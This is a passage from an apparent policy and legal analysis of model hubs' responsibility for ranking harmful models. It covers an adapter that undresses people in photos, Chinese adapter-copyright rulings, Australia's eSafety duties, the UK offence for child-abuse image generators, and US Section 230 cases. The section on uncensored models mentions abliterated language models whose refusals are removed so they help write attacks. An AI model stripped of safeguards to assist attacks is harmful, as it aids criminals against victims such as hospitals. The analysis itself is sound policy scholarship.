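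Keller says that if companies could reliably identify illegal material, the sensible rule would be to make them remove it, not just stop amplifying it. Demotion therefore makes most sense when staff are unsure whether a model is illegal, or when a model is lawful but too risky to promote to everyone.

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek would look beyond individual demotions. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), she argues that regulators should concentrate on the decisions companies make before any particular case arises. She objects to treating moderators like judges who apply rules to one post after another, and describes moderation as "a project of mass speech administration" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2022). The title of a reply in the same law review's forum, *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, suggests that she exaggerates the view she attacks.

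For a hub, her approach means asking whether one adapter should have ranked tenth, and also why anything can reach the first page without review, who decided that, and what they knew. Thompson adds that the hub should assign particular people to watch for such faults, so that everyone knows whom to blame if the same failure happens again. But I doubt a victim would be satisfied to hear that the system was reasonable. Once she reports the adapter that someone used on her, the hub owes her a decision about that file.

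### Posts and models

Keller, Gillespie, Douek and Narayanan all write mainly about posts. Much of what they say also applies to models, including that no ordering is neutral, that demotion is secret and that upstream decisions matter. But someone who downloads a model can keep using it, whereas seeing a post is a single exposure.

Suppose that 1,000 people a day see a hateful post, another 1,000 a day download an adapter for undressing people in photos, and the hub makes both impossible to find after five days. The post reaches no one after the first 5,000 people, but the adapter is still on 5,000 computers. If 5% of the people who downloaded it each use it on one new person a month, they will make fake nudes of 3,000 people over the following year, all of them after the hub acted. In Lepora and Goodin's terms, the hub's contribution is more serious because it is hard to reverse. Checking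 a model before it trends therefore does far more good than demoting it afterwards.

Hosted inference is easier to reverse. The hub can switch off a Space and immediately end its use there, although the pictures people have already made remain. A hub that runs a model is closer to the harm than one that only ranks it, and because it also has more power to stop the harm, it has less excuse for letting it continue.

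Demoting or hiding a model can deprive people of a tool for work that has nothing to do with the uploader's opinions, whereas hiding a post mostly reduces the speaker's audience. For this reason, Gorwa and Veale argue that deciding what to do about models involves more than balancing free expression against public safety.

### The undressing adapter

In the worked case, the arguments in the hub's defence mostly fail once somebody at the hub knows what the adapter does. The adapter has few lawful uses. An adult could use it on a picture of herself, and a researcher might want its output to train a detector, but neither needs it to be publicly listed. Keller's point about removal applies here, because a hub that can identify the adapter well enough to demote it can also delete it, and demotion would still leave it available to anyone who searches.

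If the hub leaves the adapter up after learning what it is, the hub is to blame for hosting it, and more to blame if it ranks the adapter highly. The existence of other undressing tools doesn't excuse this.

Before anyone at the hub knows that its list is promoting a dangerous adapter, the hub's blame depends on how it set up the list and what it had reason to expect. In 2022 a small company might reasonably have failed to foresee that an automatic ranking would promote undressing tools. Hugging Face could not make that excuse now. Even so, its fault would be negligence, which is less serious than featuring the adapter on purpose or paying someone to make it.

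### The uncensored model

An uncensored language model, such as an abliterated GLM-5.3, is a harder case. Some people just want a model that doesn't lecture them. A security team may want one to help write working attacks to test its own network, because an ordinary model may decline. The security trade calls such authorised attacks "offensive security", so a page that advertises the model for "offensive" work doesn't prove that its maker meant it for criminals.

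Complicity requires someone to do wrong, and most of the uncensored model's users don't. In the invented figures, the ranking added 1,800 users after allowing for substitutes. Of these, 36 became attackers and 1,764 did nothing wrong, which is 49 lawful users for every attacker. If nine in ten users of an undressing adapter used it on someone who hadn't agreed, the same 1,800 would include 1,620 wrongdoers and 180 others. Hiding the uncensored model would therefore inconvenience far more innocent people for each wrongdoer stopped than hiding the adapter would.

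That doesn't settle the matter, because one ransomware attack on a hospital could do more harm than 49 people suffer from having to search a little longer. Among lawful users, security professionals would lose little if the model disappeared from the default list but stayed in search, because they know what they need and will look for it. Casual visitors would lose the most. The few attackers among them are probably the least skilled, but that is less reassuring now that the model makes up for some of the skill they lack.

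A hub could reasonably keep such a model searchable but off the default list, provided it tells the uploader. Removing the model would burden testers more than delisting it would, since they might have to get it from a site that screens less carefully for malware. If the hub leaves it on an automatic list, I would blame the hub somewhat, but much less than for the undressing adapter. I would blame it more if staff featured the model for complying with attack requests, or if the hub ran it for anonymous visitors without checking what they asked for.

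A hub can also become more to blame without changing its ranking, because the same ranking becomes harder to justify as base models get better at attacking computers.

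## Court rulings and laws that deal with model hubs directly

Two Chinese courts have recently ruled on whether platforms where users train and share adapters are liable. One found the platform liable and the other did not. Australia has binding rules that impose duties on model hubs, and British ministers have drafted a criminal offence that would cover some of the models that hubs store.

### The Ultraman case

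In February 2024 the Shanghai company Xinchuanghua sued Shuimu Intelligent Technology, a Hangzhou company, over copies of Ultraman, a giant hero from a Japanese science fiction franchise, according to a case summary by the law firm CMS. Shuimu ran a platform called Tentacle AI in the translation used by Shanghai YaoWang Law Offices' *Landmark Ruling On AI-Generated Content And Copyright Infringement In China* (2025). Users had uploaded pictures of Ultraman, chosen one of the platform's base models and trained LoRA adapters that drew him. Anyone else could load such an adapter, type a prompt and get a close likeness.

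China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court*, an English account of the court's announcement, reports that Ultraman pictures and adapters appeared on the platform's homepage and under the headings "Recommendations" and "IP Works". In Chinese business usage, an "IP" is a franchise or well-known character, so Shuimu had set aside a page for material that usually has an owner.

Xinchuanghua asked for RMB 300,000. Shuimu replied that the safe harbour for platforms protected it because it had only built a service out of open-source models and users supplied every training picture.

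On 25 September 2024, the Hangzhou Internet Court found that Shuimu had not directly infringed, because there was no evidence that it had joined with its users to supply the pictures. The court also held that a platform doesn't necessarily have to check users' uploads in advance, but can be liable for helping users infringe if it is at fault for the particular infringement. It weighed four factors to decide whether Shuimu was at fault.

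Shuimu charged membership fees and rewarded users for publishing models, so the court expected it to know more about what its users made than the developer of an open-source base model would. The court then considered how obvious the infringement was. Ultraman is famous, anyone browsing the homepage and categories could see several copies of him, and the adapters' cover pictures also showed him.

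The court also found that Shuimu should have foreseen that infringing pictures would spread. An image generator's results are normally unpredictable, but this adapter drew the same character reliably, and other users could keep reusing it. Finally, the court considered Shuimu's precautions. The company's terms told users that it would not review their uploads, and according to another law firm, Hogan Lovells, the evidence didn't clearly show a complaints channel in an obvious place on the site. After Xinchuanghua sued, Shuimu blocked Ultraman material and began checking for infringement, which the court took as proof that it could have done so earlier.

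The court concluded that Shuimu should have known what its users were doing (constructive knowledge) and had taken too little care. The company had to pay RMB 30,000 (about US$4,200) for losses and legal costs, a tenth of the claim. The court also ordered Shuimu to delete the infringing pictures and adapters, stop offering those adapters, and take effective steps against further infringement (Ma, Xu and Wu, 2026, in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*). Those terms probably matter more to a platform than the money. The court refused to make Shuimu delete everything connected with Ultraman, because people may lawfully study the character or enjoy him privately.

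Xinchuanghua appealed, arguing that Shuimu had also competed unfairly. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment on 30 December 2024, according to CMS and Hogan Lovells. (Song and Wang, in another legal commentary, give the date as 20 December.) The appeal judges took the steps Shuimu made after the lawsuit as a sign of good faith, although the trial judges had held the same steps against it. Both views can be right, since Shuimu could have acted in good faith but too late.

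### What the "Recommendations" page counted for

The court brought up the homepage while discussing how obvious the infringement was, so it treated recommending the adapters as evidence of what Shuimu should have noticed, not as a wrong in itself. Hogan Lovells reads the judgment more strongly and writes that the platform "actively featured" the images. The English account of the court's announcement does not specify whether staff or software chose the items under "Recommendations".

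Whether staff or software picked the Ultraman adapters matters a lot for a hub with a Trending list. If staff picked them, the case is about featuring, and few people would be surprised that a company is liable for what its staff feature. If software picked them, the court expected the company to notice what its own automatic list had put on the front page. I think the reasoning supports liability either way, because the court considered what anyone browsing the site would have seen, not who had put it there.

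By the same reasoning, a hub should face less legal risk for models further down the list. Hugging Face's staff could look through the 30 models on the first Trending page every morning, and a court might well expect them to. It would be much harder to argue that they should have noticed a model on page 90.

Shuimu's rewards for publishing models played a more direct part. The court listed them among its reasons for expecting more care from Shuimu, whether or not the platform displayed a particular adapter. Civitai also rewards model makers, so it would have trouble distinguishing itself from Shuimu on this point.

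### The Medusa case

Medusa is a character in *Battle Through the Heavens*, a Chinese fantasy novel that became an animated series. A user surnamed Li used more than twenty images of her captured from the animation to train an adapter with an AI platform's "Train LoRA" tool. The adapter passed the platform's automated check, and Li published it there. Other users could produce pictures of a character like Medusa by typing a prompt, according to a Chinese press report in OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025).

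On 3 November 2025 the Jinshan District People's Court in Shanghai ordered Li to pay the owner RMB 30,000 for losses and RMB 20,000 for the costs of enforcing its rights, because Li had copied the character for commercial purposes and made her available to the public online. Hogan Lovells' *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company* adds that Li did not infringe the separate right to adapt the work, because neither the adapter nor its pictures contained enough of Li's creative effort to count as a work.

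The court cleared the platform, which had taken no part in collecting the images, training the adapter or publishing it. The company had warned users about infringement and had a complaints channel and a review process. When the lawsuit arrived, it removed every Medusa adapter, added keywords to its filter and passed the complaint on to overseas platforms.

| | Ultraman (Hangzhou) | Medusa (Shanghai) |
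|---|---|---|
| Who trained the adapter | Users, with the platform's tool | One user, with the platform's tool |
| Where the platform showed such material | Homepage, "Recommendations" and "IP Works" | An anime section; the owner said the platform also recommended the adapters |
| Precautions before the lawsuit | Terms that disclaimed any review; no clearly visible complaints channel | Warnings to users, a complaints channel and a check before publication |
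| Response to the lawsuit | Blocked the material and began reviews | Removed all the adapters, updated its filter and passed on the complaint |
| Result | Platform liable for RMB 30,000 | User liable for RMB 50,000; platform cleared |

Both platforms acted once the owners had sued, so the different outcomes seem to be due mostly to the precautions each platform already had. The court gave the Shanghai company credit for its check even though the check had let the Medusa adapter through. The character's fame explains less, since a moderator in Shanghai had good reason to recognise Medusa. The animated series topped Tencent Video's chart of paid shows in the first half of 2025.

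According to Hogan Lovells, the owner alleged that the platform had hosted and recommended infringing adapters, including several of other characters from the series. The published summaries don't suggest that the court held this, or the anime section, against the platform. But the judgment was not public when Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote about it in *Intellectual Property 2026*. The judges may have found that the platform hadn't recommended the adapters, or thought that recommending them made no difference.

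MLex's *China's AI copyright rulings diverge on platform fault, align on liability baseline* (2025) attributes the contrast to a distinction between neutral service providers and companies that take a more active part in making and distributing content. Extending that distinction, Cheng Nian, a lawyer quoted in the press report on the Medusa case, thinks a platform that sets up a section for a particular character, or designs its site to steer users towards one, may turn from a technical service into a producer of content. The law professor Xiong (2025), in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*, an article on platforms' copyright liability, would treat platforms as ordinary network services and apply the rules for storage hosts by analogy.

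Platforms can also be liable for running a model. In a different Ultraman case in February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court held a platform directly liable and awarded RMB 10,000 because its chatbot drew Ultraman when a user asked for him. No user had trained an adapter in that case, and Ma and colleagues note that an outside company supplied the drawing function. Shuimu's service also generated pictures, but users had supplied the adapter that made the pictures look like Ultraman, and the Hangzhou court treated those users as the infringers.

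### The undressing adapter in a Chinese court

A girl whose classmate used AI to make a nude image from her photograph would sue over her personality rights rather than copyright. In Chinese law, these rights protect a person's likeness, privacy and reputation, among other things. Courts have already heard such claims about AI. China IP Law Update (2025) reproduces a collection of Beijing Internet Court cases, including one in which a person surnamed Yin sued a technology company and others over the use of Yin's voice. The rule that a platform must act against obvious infringement comes from China's Civil Code, which covers personality rights as well as copyright.

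If the undressing adapter had appeared on Shuimu's "Recommendations" page, and the terms still disclaimed any review, the Ultraman reasoning would point to liability. The victim isn't famous, but that would hardly help the company, because the adapter's title and sample pictures show what it is for and nobody could think strangers had agreed to it. The adapter also does its one job reliably, other users can reuse it, and the company earns fees.

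A platform with the Shanghai company's precautions would have a better defence, though a weaker one than the company had against Medusa's owner. The girl usually can't name the adapters she wants removed, as the owner could, so a promise to act quickly on complaints protects her much less, and a court could reasonably expect the platform to search for such adapters itself. It is also unclear how either court would rule if the boy had downloaded the adapter and made the picture at home, since in both copyright cases users made and shared the pictures on the platform.

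In both courts, the platform's liability depended on whether it was at fault in hosting. Curation mattered in Hangzhou because it made the platform's ignorance harder to believe and because rewards justified a stricter standard of care.

### Australia's standard for model hubs

Australia regulates model hubs directly. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, made a binding industry standard, *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material)*, which took effect on 22 December 2024. It covers websites and apps that Australians use, wherever the company is based, and has a category for model hubs called "model distribution platform". These services have "a purpose which includes making available machine learning models" and let users upload them. Hugging Face and Civitai clearly fit this definition.

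The standard deals with two classes of material. Class 1A is child sexual exploitation material, material that promotes terrorism, and extreme depictions of crime and violence. Class 1B is less extreme crime and violence material, and material about illegal drugs. Computer-generated pictures count in the same way as photographs. These are the duties of a model distribution platform:

| Duty | What the hub must do | What triggers it |
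|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | Ban both classes of material; require uploaders to take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that a model could make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material; reserve the power to suspend users and remove models; publish all this in plain language | Being a hub |
| Enforcement | Use those powers appropriately, and be able to show in court that it did | Learning of a breach |
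| Ending breaches | Have procedures that stop a breach involving class 1A material and make another less likely | Learning of a breach |
| Removal | Remove child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material as soon as practicable, close repeat offenders' accounts and keep them from returning | Learning that someone has used the hub for it |
| Action on models | Take appropriate action, such as limiting access to the model | Learning that someone has used a model on the hub to make such material |
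| Deterrence | Run systems that effectively deter and disrupt attempts to use the hub for such material | Being a hub |
| Notification | Tell the police if material points to a serious and immediate threat to someone in Australia; tell a specialist organisation about material not already on record | Finding the material |
| Complaints | Offer an easy reporting tool, hide the complainant's identity from other users, investigate, and report the outcome | Being a hub, then receiving a report |
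| Accountability | Keep records for two years; tell eSafety about new features that significantly raise the risk of the most harmful material; report on its compliance and on how many models broke its terms | Being a hub, changing a feature, or a request from eSafety |

eSafety's *Registration of the Designated Internet Services Standard* (2024) explains that if a hub doesn't comply, the regulator can issue a formal warning or an infringement notice, accept a binding undertaking, or go to court for an injunction or a civil penalty. The penalty can reach A$49.5 million.

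All these duties apply to hubs because they host models that other people upload, and most begin when the hub learns certain facts. None mentions ranking, recommending or featuring, so a hub owes the same duties whether it lists models in random order or sells places on its homepage.

Curation could still matter indirectly. A hub can hardly claim to deter visitors if its default list leads them to a model for abusing children. The standard also forbids a service from making a "material change" without first assessing the risk, unless the change won't increase that risk. A new default ranking that moved undressing tools up the list might count, though eSafety would have to argue that it does.

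A hub that lets users run models takes on fewer extra duties than one would expect. A standalone site that undresses people in photographs can count as a "high impact generative AI" service, unless it has controls that make the risk immaterial. Such a service must prevent output that contains child sexual exploitation material, test its models regularly, and have systems that detect child abuse material in prompts and output. A note in the standard keeps a hub out of that category even if its users can run a hosted model to make the same kind of picture. A Space that undresses people in the browser therefore comes under lighter rules than an independent website running the same adapter. Perhaps eSafety didn't want one feature to bring a whole hub under the heavier rules, but the result is odd, because the hub controls the computers that make the picture just as the website does.

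### A classmate of fifteen, a student of nineteen

If the girl in the worked case is 15, the picture is child sexual exploitation material. Once the hub learns that someone used the undressing adapter to make it, the hub must act on the adapter, even though the adapter contains no illegal picture. The hub doesn't have to decide whether the file is content or a tool, which was one of the difficulties Gorwa and Veale described. A model hub's complaints duty also covers material made with its models, so the girl could report a picture that exists only in a group chat. She would still have to find out which hub the adapter came from.

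If she is 19, a nude picture of her normally falls into neither class, however cruel it is. Australia has separate rules on intimate images of adults, but her complaint wouldn't trigger the duties in the table. The standard would therefore cover only one of the two people wronged by the same adapter in the same place on the same list.

The required terms of use narrow that gap, because an adapter that undresses a woman of 19 will also undress a girl of 15. An uploader who has done nothing to prevent this is probably in breach before anybody uses the file. Once the hub's staff know what the adapter is and that its maker took no precautions, they must enforce the terms. In practice, a hub could hardly keep a general undressing adapter on its site and still comply.

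### Hugging Face changes its terms

In November 2025 eSafety (2025) announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after the regulator raised concerns about compliance. The Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said Australians had downloaded models from hubs such as Hugging Face and used them to make sexual images of children, including real children and survivors of abuse. She said eSafety had also seen such sites host "nudify" models.

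The resulting clause is broader than the standard requires. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026) reproduces the text, under which uploaders must take the required steps before uploading "any content to the Hub, particularly any ML Artifacts", so it covers datasets and Spaces as well as models. The clause mainly affects the company, because the standard requires Hugging Face to enforce it once the company knows that an uploader has broken it, whether a user reported the breach or the company found it.

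eSafety described hosting platforms as gatekeepers, much like app stores. The outcomes differed, though. eSafety (2026) lists among its results that Apple and Google removed OmeTV, an app for video chats with strangers, from their stores after the regulator contacted them. From Hugging Face it got a new clause in the terms. That clause may lead to removals, but it was already seven months old when Transformer reported on the user hosting undressing adapters of public figures.

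Hugging Face's public report threads may also break an Australian rule that users there must be able to complain without other users learning who they are, even indirectly. A pseudonymous account or the option to report by email may be enough to comply.

### GitHub's argument that it is not a model hub

GitHub disputes that the rules for hubs apply to it. In emails released by eSafety, the regulator told the company in May 2025 that it considered GitHub a model distribution platform and doubted that it was complying. One of its examples was Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model that people had reportedly used to make child abuse images. eSafety wrote that GitHub might have removed the original, but that the same model or a very similar one was still available there.

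GitHub answered that its site exists for working on code. It blocks files over 100 MiB, its separate system for larger files is not widely used, and it does not consider distributing models one of the platform's purposes. eSafety replied in June that making models available need only be one of a site's purposes, and that GitHub lets users upload models even if the site is poorly suited to hosting them. It added that code for training or using a model also counts.

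The size limit is a poor argument when applied to adapters. A full model of 14 gigabytes would have to be split into 134 pieces to keep each under 100 MiB, but an adapter of 55 megabytes fits in a single file. GitHub can easily store the small files that matter most in the worked case.

GitHub also runs GitHub Models, a short catalogue of models that the company selects itself, with content filters that users can't switch off. eSafety cited the catalogue as proof that making models available was one of GitHub's purposes, and the ordinary code site as the place where users could upload models. GitHub objected that these were separate features, that users couldn't add anything to the catalogue, and that it didn't host the models listed there. GitHub was still contesting the label at the end of the exchange.

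I find eSafety's reading of the wording stronger, but GitHub has a fair complaint about the effect of that reading. The curated part of GitHub's service helped bring the whole site under rules meant for open uploading, so a company in GitHub's position could lower its legal risk by closing the curated part, even though it is safer than open uploading.

GitHub also said that it couldn't detect misuse of models it doesn't run. This is true, but most of the duties begin only when a hub learns of a problem, and GitHub, like Hugging Face, can learn of problems through complaints.

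### The 2025 code and the planned duty of care

A second set of Australian rules covers pornography and other material that is unsuitable for children. eSafety's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code (Class1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025) defines a model distribution platform in the same way but requires far less of it. A hub must have terms that require customers to obey Australian content laws, though its existing terms may already be enough. It must take proportionate action against customers who don't obey those laws and give people a way to contact it, which can be just an email address. It must also answer eSafety's messages promptly and report on its compliance when asked.

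Elsewhere in the same code, certain AI services that also show pornography must give users safety tools, such as "removing material from marketing and/or recommender systems". So the drafters had thought about recommendations, but the table for model hubs has no similar measure and doesn't require age checks. A hub could put an adapter for making ordinary pornography at the top of its default list without breaking any of the measures in that table.

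The planned digital duty of care could change this. The government announced it in November 2024, and it is still a draft. Platforms would have to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, so a regulator could examine a service's design as well as its handling of individual items. A default ranking is part of a hub's design, and Hugging Face has had plenty of warning about undressing tools. If the final law covers model hubs and the relevant harms, a hub might have to answer for ranking the adapter used to digitally undress the 19-year-old.

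### Britain's offence for AI image generators

In February 2025 the UK Home Office announced a criminal offence aimed at AI tools built to produce child sexual abuse images, and the government put it in the Crime and Policing Bill. Under the bill as drafted, anyone who makes, adapts, possesses, supplies or offers to supply a "CSA image-generator" could face up to five years in prison. The term covers programs and electronic information made or adapted to create such images, which would include an adapter trained for that purpose.

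A hub that stores the adapter arguably possesses it and supplies it to everyone who downloads it. The draft therefore protects internet services on much the same terms as older British laws on illegal material. Roughly, a host commits no offence by storing a user's file if it doesn't know what the file is and removes it promptly once it finds out. Because the test is actual knowledge, the constructive knowledge that made Shuimu liable probably wouldn't be enough to convict a hub.

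Curation would matter mainly as evidence of what the hub knew, and a staff pick would be much stronger evidence than a popularity ranking or a paid slot. Staff who have doubts about a file can't easily resolve them by running the model, because making such pictures is already a crime. In November 2025 the government proposed letting authorised testers legally check whether models can make them.

The undressing adapter would probably fall outside the offence, because the definition depends on what a generator was made or adapted for, and this one was built to undress people in general. The boy who used it on a girl of 15 would have committed an existing crime by making the picture, but his use wouldn't make the adapter a generator made for child abuse. Marketing it with the word "schoolgirl", as eSafety says one nudification company did with its service, would be evidence that it falls within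 the offence.

Ministers have also tried to close this gap. In January 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the government would use the same bill to ban nudification tools. The EU has since banned AI systems of that kind. A ban on supplying the tools would cover the adapter whatever the victim's age, and a hub's liability would then depend on the protection Parliament gave hosts.

The House of Commons passed the bill in June 2025, and the House of Lords was still examining it at the start of 2026. Parliament often delays the start of new offences, so whether this one covers events later in 2026 depends on when it came into force. A hub isn't guilty of possessing a file before that date, but it can be guilty afterwards if the file is still on its servers and its staff know what it is, no matter when it was uploaded.

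## Judging the case under US law

The Chinese courts first considered whether the platform was at fault, but an American judge would usually start with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that ends many lawsuits against websites before anyone examines fault. Suppose the girl in the worked case lives in the US and learns that a hub's default list led her classmate to the undressing adapter. She can sue the boy, and the uploader too if she can identify him, because Section 230 doesn't protect people from claims about what they made themselves. If she sues the hub, its lawyers will ask the judge to dismiss her claim.

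### What Section 230 covers

Section 230 forbids courts to treat a website as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Federal appeals courts, called circuits, apply the law in slightly different ways. According to the Fourth Circuit's *M.P. v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2025), to be protected, a company has to show that it runs an online service, that the claim holds it responsible as a publisher or speaker, and that the information came from another "information content provider". That term covers anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Every hub runs an online service, so any dispute will be about the other two conditions.

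Congress passed Section 230 after a New York court ruled in 1995 that Prodigy, an early online service, was a publisher of its users' posts, partly because it screened and edited its message boards. Under that ruling, moderating increased a website's liability. A hub can therefore argue that sorting, labelling and removing models is the kind of work Congress wanted to encourage.

The main limit on the protection comes from a 2008 Ninth Circuit case about Roommates.com, a site that matched people renting out rooms with people looking for one. The site required subscribers to select their sex, sexual orientation and family status from menus, and used the answers in its searches. The court held that the site had helped develop the discriminatory profiles, under a test that a website develops content by "materially contributing to its alleged unlawfulness" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, 2008).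 The site kept its protection for an open comments box because users decided what to write there.

Eleven years later, in *Dyroff v. The Ultimate Software Group, Inc* (2019), the Ninth Circuit applied this material contribution test to recommendations. Wesley Greer had asked in a group on Experience Project, a social network, where he could buy heroin. The site's software recommended groups to users, including heroin groups, and emailed Greer when a dealer posted in his. The heroin he bought from the dealer contained fentanyl, and he died the next day. His mother argued that the site had steered users towards drugs. The judges called its recommendations and notifications "content-neutral tools", which worked the same way for every group, and rejected her claims.

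The Second Circuit, which covers Hugging Face's home state of New York, had reached the same result a few weeks earlier in *Force v. Facebook*. Victims of Hamas attacks in Israel and their families said that Facebook's algorithms had helped Hamas find sympathisers. The court answered that matching readers with content is an essential result of publishing it.

Under these rulings, a Trending list built on likes is fairly safe. The formula treats an undressing adapter and a speech recogniser alike, and the uploader supplies the file, the title and the tags. Tags that uploaders invent resemble the comments box on Roommates.com. A hub would be in more danger if it wrote a menu of purposes that included undressing. The judges in *Dyroff* contrasted Experience Project with Backpage, a classified-ads site. Minors who sued Backpage alleged that the posting rules in its "escorts" section were designed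 to help pimps. A hub would look more like Backpage if it opened a section for undressing tools and advised uploaders on how to word their pages to avoid complaints.

Ordinary search filters seem safe from liability. In 2019 the Wisconsin Supreme Court, in *Daniel v. Armslist*, protected a gun-listing site whose filters let buyers look only for private sellers, who don't have to run background checks. Hugging Face's filter for adapters of a given base model has many more innocent uses.

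App stores are the closest match to hubs, since they also distribute software that outsiders wrote. In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), users lost cryptocurrency through a fake wallet app from Apple's App Store. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred their claims about Apple's decision to list the app, even though Apple reviews apps before listing them. Section 230 did not bar their claims about Apple's own assurances that the store was safe, but those claims failed because the users had pleaded them in too little detail. A hub's safety promises could likewise expose it to liability, though the girl can hardly say she relied on them.

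### The disagreement over recommendations

In *Gonzalez v. Google*, the family of Nohemi Gonzalez, a student killed by Islamic State gunmen in Paris in 2015, argued that YouTube had recommended the group's videos. In 2023 the Supreme Court declined to decide whether Section 230 covers recommendations, because the family seemed to have little or no claim even if the law didn't apply.

A year later, the Third Circuit ruled against TikTok in *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc.* (2024). TikTok's algorithm had shown a ten-year-old, Nylah Anderson, a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. She tried it and died. The judges relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court had said eight weeks earlier that a platform expresses itself when it curates a feed. They reasoned that if the feed is TikTok's own speech under the First Amendment, it is also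 TikTok's own speech under Section 230, which protects a company only from claims about other people's speech.

The ruling doesn't clearly cover a Trending list. TikTok's algorithm used details such as the viewer's age as well as online activity, and TikTok accepted that the complaint did not describe an algorithm that responds only to what users do online. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court had declined to say whether an algorithm that responds only to online activity is expressive, and the Third Circuit didn't decide that either. The Third Circuit also suggested that TikTok might have kept its protection if Nylah had found the video by searching. A good test of *Anderson* would therefore involve a boy who clicks on a staff pick rather than one who types the adapter's name into a search box.

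The Third Circuit covers only Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but a plaintiff can usually sue a company where it is incorporated, and many American technology companies are incorporated in Delaware. A hub incorporated there could have to defend its rankings in the Third Circuit even if it has no office in the region.

Judge Paul Matey, who agreed with part of the result in *Anderson*, would put more weight on what the platform knew. In his view, Section 230 protects TikTok for hosting videos, but not for knowingly distributing ones that could do harm. Under that reading, a hub would lose protection if it left the adapter up after someone had reported it, whatever its rank. Most courts have rejected this view since the Fourth Circuit decided *Zeran v. America Online* in 1997.

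In *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit* (2024), law professor Eric Goldman criticized *Anderson*, objecting that holding the wrong party liable does the victims no justice. Tom McBrien of the privacy group EPIC liked the outcome better than the argument. In *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning* (2024), he agreed that Section 230 should not cover TikTok's own design choices. The weak point is the step from the First Amendment to Section 230, because choosing what to publish can be expressive even when others wrote it. A newspaper editor who picks six readers' letters for a page expresses something by choosing them, but the readers still wrote the letters.

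The Fourth Circuit also used a newspaper comparison in *M.P. v. Meta*. The plaintiff argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalise Dylann Roof, who murdered her father, Clementa Pinckney, and eight other people at a church in Charleston in 2015. The majority compared the algorithm to an editor deciding what goes on the front page, and held that a company doesn't stop being a publisher when it automates the job or does it for profit. The Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Sue Meta Over Church Shooting* (2025).

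Judge Allison Rushing dissented in part. She agreed that Section 230 covers the recommendation implied by giving someone's post a prominent position, but not Facebook's suggestions of "Groups You Should Join", because Facebook wrote those words itself. On her view, a hub would keep its protection for a model's place in Trending but could lose it for a staff note urging visitors to try the model. A bare heading such as "Featured Models" falls somewhere in between.

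New York's highest court avoided the issue on 23 November 2026. Survivors and relatives of victims of the 2022 Buffalo supermarket shooting, in which a racist gunman killed ten people, had sued several platforms for helping to radicalise him. The court ruled against them by four votes to three (Peltz, 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*). It upheld the dismissal under Section 230 of the claims against Discord, Twitch and 4chan. For Meta, Google and Reddit, it held that the shooting was not a foreseeable consequence of how the companies had designed their sites.

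Judge Caitlin Halligan cast the deciding vote. She wrote that the court's older test, which protects "traditional editorial functions", does little to show whether modern platforms are performing such a function (Goldman, 2026, *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*). The three dissenters would have let the case against the social media companies go ahead, so, counting Halligan, at least four of the seven judges seem unwilling to treat algorithmic recommendations as plainly protected. *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the Knight Institute's page on its brief in the case, favours a middle position in which platforms keep their protection unless they contribute something beyond amplification.

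A successful Section 230 defence now costs more, because in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a company can't immediately appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case on that ground. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, explains that the judges saw the law as a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued, and complains that its real value was in ending weak cases early. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, makes a similar complaint for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. A small hub that expects to win after two years of litigation may still prefer to settle, or to delete anything that might get it sued.

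### The ranking as the hub's own speech

If a ranking is the hub's own speech, the hub can invoke the First Amendment instead of Section 230. In July 2025 the New York Appellate Division, which heard the Buffalo case before it reached the state's highest court, thought that Section 230 protected the platforms if the recommendations were other people's speech, and that the First Amendment protected them if the recommendations were their own.

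That reasoning gives platforms too much protection, since the First Amendment doesn't protect all speech. Newspapers can be liable for libel. Advertising gets less protection than other speech, and an advertisement that proposes something illegal gets none. If staff feature the undressing adapter with a line saying it works on anyone's photo, the First Amendment will do little to protect the hub.

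The more mechanically a hub's list follows users' likes, the weaker the hub's claim that the list is its own expression and the stronger its claim that the list is a neutral tool. Staff picks strengthen the first claim and weaken the second. A hub will be tempted to call its list expression when a state tries to regulate it and a neutral tool when a victim sues. Justice Clarence Thomas complained about this inconsistency in 2024, in a dissent that the Third Circuit quoted in *Anderson*.

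Judges are also beginning to disagree about the free speech question. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Jose refused to block a California law that restricts children's access to personalised feeds. Masnick (2026), who is hostile to the ruling, says in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* that the judge treated removing posts as protected speech and recommending them as unprotected. The law would not cover Hugging Face's Trending list if, as it seems, every visitor sees the same list.

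The Algorithm Accountability Act, which Senators John Curtis and Mark Kelly introduced in November 2025, would go further by requiring social media companies to take reasonable care to prevent their recommendation algorithms from causing foreseeable injury or death. The bill would probably not help the girl, because a fake nude does not normally cause death or the kind of physical injury the bill covers, and a court might not count a model hub as social media.

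### Whether weights are information

All of these cases were about posts, videos or apps, and Section 230 protects a host only for "information". The law doesn't define the word, and the Fourth Circuit treats it as a synonym for "content". A judge would probably count an adapter as information too, because the Ninth Circuit protected Apple for a wallet app and other courts have long treated computer code as speech.

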